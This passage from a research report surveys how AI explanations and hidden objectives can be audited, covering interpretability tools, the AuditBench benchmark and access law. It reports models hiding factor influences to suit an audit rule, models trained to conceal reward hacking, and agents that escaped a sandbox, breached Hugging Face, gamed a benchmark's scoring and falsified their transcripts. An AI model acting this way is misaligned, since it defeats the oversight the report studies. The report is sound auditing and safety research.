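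The theorem also allows for partial faithfulness. A short explanation could correctly describe whether a model uses postcodes without determining everything else the model does. Suzuki and Wang did not work out how much partial faithfulness a short explanation can achieve. They recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete. Another option is to replace the model with a simpler one that a short explanation can describe completely, though the simpler model would perform less well.

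### Checking which factors mattered

An auditor can ask for something narrower than a full explanation, such as a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly each factor influenced a decision. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to test such reports. The auditor replaces one factor several times and counts how often the answer changes.

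In their example, a language model is asked which of two candidates is more likely to be hired, a White man who arrived on time or a Black woman who has more experience but arrived five minutes late. The model picks the man and reports an influence of 0.1 for the candidates' identity and 0.9 for the job's requirements. Replacing "White man" with "Asian woman" doesn't change the answer, so the measured influence of identity is 0. Removing the requirement for punctuality reverses the answer, so the measured influence of the requirements is 1.

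Each test requires queries, and an auditor with a limited number of queries might test only the factors listed as important in the report. Zhang and colleagues show that this rewards a developer for reporting that no factor matters. Suppose that replacing any of the factors changes the answer half the time, and the auditor tries three replacements per factor. The honest report is 0.5, but the rate measured in three trials can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so an honest report has an average squared error of 0.083. A developer that reports 0 for every factor is not tested and so receives no penalty.

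The auditor can remedy this by choosing at least some of the tests without looking at the report. If the auditor tests a factor whatever its reported value, a report of 0 has an average squared error of 0.333, four times that of the honest report. In this example, honest reporting scores better than complete silence once more than a quarter of the tests are independent of the report. Zhang and colleagues also explained the scoring to five commercial language models and let them choose how to report. Almost every time, the models switched between hiding influences and reporting them truthfully, depending on the audit rule.

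Like LIME, this test can miss factors that work together, such as two warning signs that would each be enough for a rejection.

### Checking claims against records

Some statements in an explanation can be checked against records kept outside the model. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, use such records to check an agent before it acts. The agent must fill in a form stating which request it is serving, which tool it will use, what effect the action will have and which untrusted documents it has read. A server compares these entries with the proposed command and its own records. The agent may add a reason in ordinary prose, but this can't make the server more permissive.

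Suppose a user asks an email agent to send 40 customer records to the accounts department. The command must not send more records than the number on the form, and that number must not exceed what the user's request permits. If the form gives 40 and the command would send 4,000, the server blocks the command. If the agent reports that it is very uncertain, a person reviews the action. Other security rules still apply, and the strictest result takes effect.

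Zhu and Wang tested the scheme on 136 scenarios, of which 96 contained a serious contradiction that the server should block.

| What the server checks | Serious contradictions allowed through, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| The agent has given some reason | 60 |
| The form is complete and in the right format | 55 |
| The form matches the command's tool, target and amounts | 35 |
| All entries match the command and the server's records | 0 |

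The researchers wrote both the rules and the scenarios, so the zero shows that the software follows its rules, not that it would stop an inventive attacker. The other rows are more useful because they show how little a server gains from requiring a reason or a well-formatted form. When four language models filled in the forms themselves, the server made the intended decision in 71 of 96 first attempts, and in 66 of 96 after feedback and another try.

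The server can't rule out a hidden objective because it verifies only the agent's action and not its reasoning. The records also have to be correct, and Zhu and Wang assume that the operator's administrators don't conspire to falsify them. An outside auditor can't always assume that, and would do better with records the operator doesn't control, such as the recipient's copy of an email.

The same approach can check part of a bank's explanation for rejecting a loan application. Suppose the bank says it rejected an applicant because her credit file shows two missed payments. The credit agency can confirm whether the file shows them, but the applicant can't tell from her own case whether the bank rejects other people with two missed payments.

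## Do explanations built from a model's internals verify more?

A credit agency can confirm that an applicant missed two payments, but not that the missed payments made the bank's model reject her. Someone with white-box access to the model might find out. Explanation methods that use a model's internals can't give an outsider this access, because they require it. They could still help people who have access verify claims, particularly claims that something is absent, such as a hidden objective. A model's internals are one of the few places where a well-concealed objective might show.

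### Turning activations into features and text

An activation is a list of thousands of numbers that mean little to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each activation *h* as a combination of a few items from a long list of directions:

*h* ≈ *a*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *a*<sub>*m*</sub>*d*<sub>*m*</sub>.

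Researchers call each direction *d*<sub>*k*</sub> a feature. At any moment nearly all the strengths *a*<sub>*k*</sub> are zero, so the method is called sparse. To label a feature, researchers find the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common, such as criticism of government.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two practical problems: even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of them concern syntax or word choice. One remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before decomposing them. In one example, a chatbot says that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95, when the right answer is 88. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-level feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Averaging also loses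 detail. A language model could pick out the right turn from ten candidates 95% of the time using ordinary features, but only 74% of the time with turn-level ones.

Other tools produce sentences, among them the natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into text and back. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises as the average of

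1 − cos(*ĥ*, *h*),

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Developers of these tools also use the quality of the reconstruction to validate them. A good score shows that the text carries much of the information in the activation, but not that every sentence in it is true. An activation oracle works differently. It is a lightly retrained copy of the model that answers questions about an activation, so an auditor can ask whether the model believes it is being tested.

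Both kinds of tool can produce false statements. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that natural language autoencoders make verifiably false claims about the text the model was reading, and that training doesn't reduce the rate. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the usual training made explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also increased the unsupported details in them. A different training objective kept the gains in usefulness and limited this increase. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced the number of false claims, but found that long training can worsen results on some auditing tasks.

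An auditor can catch a false claim about the input by reading the input, but a false claim about what the model intended is much harder to catch, and its wording doesn't show that it is false. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle's answers don't indicate how certain they are. It cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers from one set of oracles were too generic to check.

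### Testing for cause

A feature or a translated activation shows that the model's internals contain some information, but the model may not use that information to produce its answer. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explains activation patching, the most common version of this test.

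Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Let *F* be its score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". A researcher runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, but replaces the activation of one component, *k*, with the activation it had on the Eiffel Tower prompt. The effect of the component is

Δ<sub>*F*</sub>(*k*) = *F*(Colosseum prompt with *k* replaced) − *F*(Colosseum prompt).

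If *F* rises from −4 to 3, the effect is 7, which suggests that component *k* carries information about the landmark.

The result of an experiment that changes a model's internals depends on the researcher's choices. Replacing an activation can put the model in a state that no real input would produce. Measuring the effect in probabilities instead of raw scores can change which components look most important. Even if every component in a proposed mechanism has a large effect, the mechanism may not need them all, so the researcher should also remove each one in turn.

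| Tool | What the auditor gets | Does it test cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Labelled features active at each point in a text | No, unless somebody then alters the features |
| Natural language autoencoder | A short text describing an activation | No |
| Activation oracle | Answers to questions about an activation | No |
| Logit lens | The words the model would favour if its calculation stopped at an earlier layer | No |
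| Activation patching | The change in output after replacing part of the internal state | Yes, for the prompts tested |
| Steering | The change in output after adding a direction to the activations | Yes, for the prompts tested |

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard for faithfulness based on such interventions. Changing the components that an explanation names should alter the target behaviour as predicted and leave unrelated behaviour intact. For example, researchers who claim to have found the part of a model that compares items when it sorts a list should be able to make the model swap two particular items.

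An explanation that passes this test strongly supports a claim that a certain component does a certain job. But a claim that something is absent from the model is about everything else in the model. If a "deception" feature does not activate, that is weak evidence of honesty, because a feature can fail to activate in some cases of the concept it seems to represent, as Lan and colleagues warn.

### Hunting for a planted objective

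Even an accurate tool may not help an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. To measure whether a tool helps, researchers plant a secret in a model and ask people who don't know the secret to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing game of this kind that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The model's hidden objective was reward hacking, or earning high scores in training without doing what the trainers wanted, and its makers had also trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams found it.

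The game shows that a search can succeed against a model trained to hide something, but four results are too few to show how much each tool contributed. Some of the techniques in that study didn't require access to the model's internals. In one, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned to hide when speaking as the assistant. In another game, black-box access wasn't enough for auditors to tell that models were deliberately underperforming.

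Games with human teams are also hard to repeat, because players who have learned the secret can't play again. AuditBench therefore uses an AI agent as the investigator.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or keeping a secret geopolitical loyalty. They taught each behaviour to some models through conversations that demonstrated it, and to others through 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the assistant had shown it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others. This gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

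The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of target and tool.

| What the investigator had in addition to chat | Success rate over all models |
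|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user messages or prefilling, with prompts written by the investigator | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| User messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (starting the target's reply for it), with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to internals. The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their value depended on how the researchers had trained the target model.

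| How the target learned its behaviour | Training against confession | White-box tools, on average, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | Both about 34% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

White-box tools did better in some cases than their averages suggest. On a model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But the agent found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools that use a helper model. No white-box tool helped the agent discover that another target gave only positive feedback to people who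 said they worked at Anthropic. When the agent had that target write users' messages, the invented users kept mentioning Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in up to 15 of 16 runs.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal good evidence without improving the agent's investigation, and they call this the tool-to-agent gap. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. One model cheated at programming by writing answers to fit the test cases. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. It missed the cheating because it didn't come up with that hypothesis, which it could have checked easily.

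### What an unsuccessful search is worth

For an absence claim, the important question is how much an auditor learns from finding nothing. Every AuditBench model had something to find, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would accuse a clean model. Assume, generously, that it never would. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour like those in the benchmark, and uses a tool that finds such behaviours 58% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

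(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%.

The average success rate across tools was 22.2% for the hardest models, which learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession. At that rate, a failed search lowers the chance only from 10% to about 8%.

Real audits could go better or worse than this. The investigator was a small model that often neglected its tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents might narrow the gap. But the researchers planted each behaviour with narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than an objective that emerges gradually, and they tested mainly one base model. The white-box tools helped with only one of the four training recipes, and no one knows which recipe produces models most like a future model with hidden behaviour.

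### Reports that cite the wrong internals

Internal evidence may also mislead the person or system that writes the audit report. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested this with 60 passages from AI laws and other governance documents. The auditor was Qwen 2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which had to write a report on each passage identifying the main issues and citing its evidence. For each passage, Yoo kept the instructions the same and varied the evidence in ten ways, which gave 600 reports.

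The surface evidence consisted of key sentences from the passage, with notes. The internal evidence came from running interpretability tools on a different model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, as it processed the passage. In one condition, Yoo secretly replaced the internal evidence with that from another passage. Human reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better on every measure except misuse of evidence.

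| Evidence given to the auditor | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface only | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal only | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Surface and internal | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Adding internal evidence to surface evidence made the reports slightly more useful overall. They were more useful in 17 cases, equally useful in 40 and less useful in three. But the auditor misused evidence more in all 60 cases. The combined package averaged about 23 items and the surface package about three, so the greater size or variety of the combined package might explain the gain. Part of the rise in misuse is expected, because the misuse score includes reliance on irrelevant internal evidence, and an auditor with only surface evidence has none to rely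 on.

With the swapped evidence, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. The auditor could still reach roughly the right conclusion by reading the passage, while citing internals unrelated to it. Only three of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. The auditor cited 93% of the available autoencoder features when they belonged to the passage and 96% when they didn't, so readers can't tell from the number of citations whether the evidence is relevant.

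Yoo also used activation patching to look for components of Gemma that affected its answers to simple questions about obligations and authority. Patching had an effect for obligations in two layers at the end of the prompt, but the effect disappeared when the prompt was reworded. It had no effect for authority. The broad labels that the auditor often cited, such as "transparency" and "accountability", therefore had little causal support.

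These results come from small models and a task about policy texts, where the passage contains the answer and internal evidence is secondary. An audit for a hidden objective has no such passage. A stronger auditor might notice the swap, and Yoo didn't test whether human auditors would. Still, the swap is an easy control that could be part of any audit. If replacing the internal evidence doesn't change a report's conclusions or confidence, that evidence wasn't supporting them.

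### The case for optimism

Developers already use internal evidence to find things that tests don't reveal. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used these autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into text, before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The translations indicated that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers checked their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts. Agents with the autoencoders also did better than agents without them on a benchmark that required investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

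Evidence of this kind helps auditors interpret ordinary tests. If a model passes every test, an auditor needs to estimate what share of them it recognised as tests, and its written reasoning may not reveal this. Anthropic's tool suggested a share of 26% for one programming benchmark. Excluding that share raises the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean tests from about 3/*n* to about 4/*n*.

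Developers may soon have to examine models' internals. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar shift from reverse-engineering whole models to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them.

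Some researchers still expect a fuller understanding. For years, many thought that models combine unrelated concepts in single neurons, partly because of examples such as a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. In the early image model that had persuaded many of them, almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. With later design improvements, but the same size and training data, at least 99% were. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, believes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If this is right, auditors could study a model's own neurons and avoid the errors that a sparse autoencoder introduces. To verify an absence claim, they would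 still have to show that no combination of those neurons produces the behaviour.

*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) proposes that developers design models for inspection from the start, with separable parts and a tamper-proof record of internal states. A certifier could then repeat a standard intervention on every new version to check that the same part still did the same job, and an insurer could price the risk that a safety mechanism fails. The paper acknowledges that the tools this requires do not yet scale to the largest models. It also warns that "explanation theater", compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny, could give auditors false confidence. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) sets out a research agenda for systems that would let experts in fields such as medicine question a model and order corrections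 without knowing how it works inside.

None of this work yet verifies that something is absent from a model. Orgad and colleagues call the problem of credibly claiming that a model has no dangerous mechanisms "largely unsolved, even for public or open-weight models", so giving auditors the weights would not be enough. *Technical primer* (2026), which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December, is also cautious about monitoring in general, because many techniques are new and researchers poorly understand how well they work.

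### Standards for interpretability findings

Auditors need some way to judge findings about a model's internals, and peer review doesn't always provide one. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performed the same task. A third study found that each was partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed.

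One proposal is for a public platform where researchers can add replications, failed attempts and criticisms to a finding at any time after publication. Practices that prove useful there would become written guidelines, and a tracking system would show which experiments and assumptions each claim rests on. The proposal already includes some simple guidelines.

| Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|
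| The explanation works only on the examples that suggested it | Test it on new inputs, including altered ones |
| The researchers show only favourable cases | Use random samples and report failures |
| The method gives convincing results for anything | Run it on a random model or with scrambled labels |
| The evidence is only a correlation | Intervene on the model and see whether its behaviour changes |

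A regulator without expertise in the subject could still ask a developer whether it had made these checks. Lan and colleagues don't want the guidelines to become a checklist that certifies a study as correct, and they think nobody should rely on an audit system until researchers have tested and refined it. Their platform would work best for models with public weights. When only the developer has the weights, outsiders can criticise a finding but can't repeat the experiment.

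### When only the developer can look

Most people who want to rely on internal evidence are in that position. A zero-knowledge proof or trusted hardware could, in principle, show that the developer ran a stated tool on the committed model and reported the result correctly, but not that a feature's label was accurate or that the translated text was true. It also wouldn't stop the developer from choosing the most reassuring results from millions of feature activations. To prevent that, an auditor could draw the transcripts at random and agree with the developer in advance on the tools and what would count as a worrying result.

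The credibility of a finding also depends partly on what the developer gains from it. Anthropic has little reason to invent the finding that its model recognises tests without saying so, because this weakens Anthropic's own safety results. Any developer would like to report that a search for hidden objectives found nothing, but that is the result current tools support least well.

Outsiders can check some internal findings through behaviour. If a developer reports that its model recognises a test by an unrealistic company name in the prompt, an auditor with black-box access can change the name and see whether the model acts differently. Here the internal evidence suggests a useful query, which a self-explanation can also do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained autoencoders for popular open models, so outsiders can measure how often the method produces false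 statements on those models, but not on Claude.

Sometimes outsiders get no internal evidence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, and that METR's 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. Activations might have provided a check on the transcripts, but METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI stated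 that its own researchers couldn't either. Investigators can examine internals after an incident only if the developer has kept the model, or a record of its activations, in a usable form.

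## What do current practice and law give to outsiders?

The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach worked at OpenAI by invitation, and most outside examination of advanced AI also depends on the developer's invitation. The developer grants access under a private contract and can influence when the work happens, what it covers and what the public learns from it. Legislators have begun to give governments access without an invitation. Separate laws require explanations for people affected by a decision, such as rejected loan applicants.

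### What evaluators usually receive

Charnock and colleagues studied public reports by developers and evaluators, and divided access into three aspects: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have. They combined these into three access levels, each including the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, including to versions without safety training; the raw chain of thought; the power to switch safety filters on and off | Training the model on the evaluator's own data; word probabilities | Activations and gradients; training the model towards any objective the evaluator chooses |
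| Information | Hidden instructions; an outline of the training data; how well the safeguards perform; brief assertions about internal tests | The methods behind internal tests; settings for the model's tools | A detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The levels are meant to make the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice more concrete. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It asks them to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret these standards as matching AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, but accept that others could match them differently. The code is more specific about time, treating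 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Evaluators have often received less than AL1. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release had a week or less. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days of access, or any white-box access to a model with private weights. Developers have sometimes provided parts of AL2. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, gave British and American government evaluators several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the filters worked.

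With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only obvious problems. Deeper access can partly make up for the lack of time. If a model gives a forbidden one-word answer 2% of the time, an evaluator who sees word probabilities can read that figure after one query, while one who sees only the answers needs about 750 queries to estimate it to within one percentage point. But one kind of access can't always replace another. Even with the model's complete documentation, an evaluator would find it very hard to detect a backdoor through queries.

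Some of the information evaluators receive is unverified. OpenAI once assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Such an assurance helps if it is true, but METR would have needed the internal results to confirm it.

### Proposals for auditing whole companies

Brundage and colleagues want to replace these arrangements with "frontier AI auditing". Independent experts would use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a leading developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, not only its products, because an unreleased model can do harm. This happened six months later in the Hugging Face breach, which was driven primarily by an internal research prototype, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

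Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Considerable reliance on what the company tells the auditors | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
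| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These levels measure something different from Charnock's, because an auditor could have a copy of the weights and still rely on the company's claim that they belong to the model in use. By this account, no audit available in January 2026 could rule out serious deception by the company.

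The proposal also addresses auditors' own incentives by requiring them to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A supervisory body could withdraw their accreditation. Audit findings would lapse automatically when an assumption behind them stopped being true, for example because the company had changed the model. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. They have direct experience of the obstacles, but their employers would also benefit from greater demand for audits.

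Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement is part of an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding, and the hiring deadline doesn't settle what the auditors will be able to see. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups had urged the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent, arguing that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose.

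### The investigation at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation shows what outsiders can establish when a company cooperates. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't learn its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, so many agents had a reason to look for ways to cheat.

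*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board that one agent had improvised in a software repository. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark scored their work so that they could fool it.

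The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The investigation did not cover whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training produced this behaviour. It also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned remedies were adequate. A regulator deciding whether a similar breach could happen would need answers to most of those questions.

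The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not search the company's systems themselves, but they could request data and question its researchers. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

### How the evidence improved

OpenAI at first planned a single two-day visit. On that visit and a second one, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. That search could miss agents that used the message board without joining the attack. After the investigators pointed out the limits of the data, OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for the message board's address. The investigators learned only then that a term they had taken for a phase of a project was the name of an agent that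 coordinated much of the work.

The investigators also tested whether the new collection was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the collection for the action that had written each one. They concluded that agents in the collection had written well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts included a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, a figure near 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, which is still precise enough to show that no large part of the activity was missing. Because the test compares two records, it would expose a gap in one but not the removal of the same material from both. The investigators saw no sign that OpenAI had removed material in this way.

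| Claim | Evidence the investigators had | How far they could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents collaborated on a large scale | Messages and transcripts that matched each other | Well supported |
| The main model was a research model not intended for production | OpenAI's statement | Not independently confirmed |
| The transcripts were unredacted | OpenAI's statement, and no visible sign of redaction | Not independently confirmed |
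| Nobody had altered the message record | No successful deletion in the transcripts, but agents gained administrator rights before OpenAI copied the record | Alteration is unlikely but possible |
| A model first gained administrator access to the repository on 26 June | OpenAI's statement | Outside the agreed scope |

Wijk and colleagues also could not exclude that agents had falsified more of their own transcripts than the small tests they detected.

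### What the investigators could not do

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. The investigators therefore had less access to that model than AL1 provides, although they had more detailed records of its behaviour than evaluators normally see. To study the agents' reasoning, they had to rely largely on the agents' chains of thought. They could read an agent's written reasons for joining the attack, but they couldn't change the task to see whether it would have acted differently.

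The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model made by OpenAI, the company they were investigating. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the model did most of the reading and produced over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. A model from another developer could have provided a second reading if OpenAI had been willing to share the transcripts.

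OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It removed some details of how the main model was trained and used, and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. In return, the investigators could tell readers whether the redactions mattered, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. Apart from any contract terms, they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They disclosed that this worry affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

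Goyal and colleagues describe the investigation by Wijk and colleagues as the only external investigation of the breach. OpenAI reports that it engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but those advisers worked for OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so their investigation doesn't confirm it.

### Powers of access in law

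No law required OpenAI to admit the investigators. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to issue a report with each new frontier model. They must also notify the state of critical safety incidents, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the law does not require them to let outsiders examine a model.

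According to Goyal and colleagues, even the duty to notify didn't apply to the breach, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, shows how such wording affects which incidents are covered. California's law and New York's RAISE Act count some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring as incidents. A federal draft would cover more incidents by dropping the requirement that actual harm occur, but it would leave out those cases of deception.

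Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). It can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92, and request corrective measures under Article 93. For an evaluation, it can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. This wording seems broad enough to cover a model's internals, although Article 92 doesn't mention weights. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

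These powers belong to the Commission, so a university researcher or a group of users gains nothing from them directly. Another weakness, according to Martino Lena, is that developers still make many of the choices behind a safety claim, such as what counts as "safe", which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. An official can receive every document and still not learn that someone made such a choice. She proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, so that developers would have to disclose them but could still decide for themselves.

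### The American bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals for frontier AI from members of the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would examine models | Main requirement |
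|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards before internal or external use |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would give evaluators the most access, letting them test models before a company's own staff use them as well as before public release. According to the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, developers would also have to report incidents and could face civil penalties. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the measures would take 18 months to come into effect,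 a long time at the current pace of AI development.

Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off in this choice of evaluators. A few who work inside companies can have extensive access, while a larger number of outside auditors can be more independent but see less. An evaluator who works beside a developer's staff every day may come to share their assumptions, and the investigators at OpenAI felt some pressure to preserve a good relationship after only six days. Government evaluators would at least not need to be invited back. They could also narrow the audit gap that Seth and Sankarapu describe, but only for the state and for people who trust its findings.

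### Duties to explain

Access laws serve people who examine a system, while duties to explain mostly serve people who use it or are affected by its decisions. The EU AI Act contains three duties to explain for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most systems that assess a person's creditworthiness.

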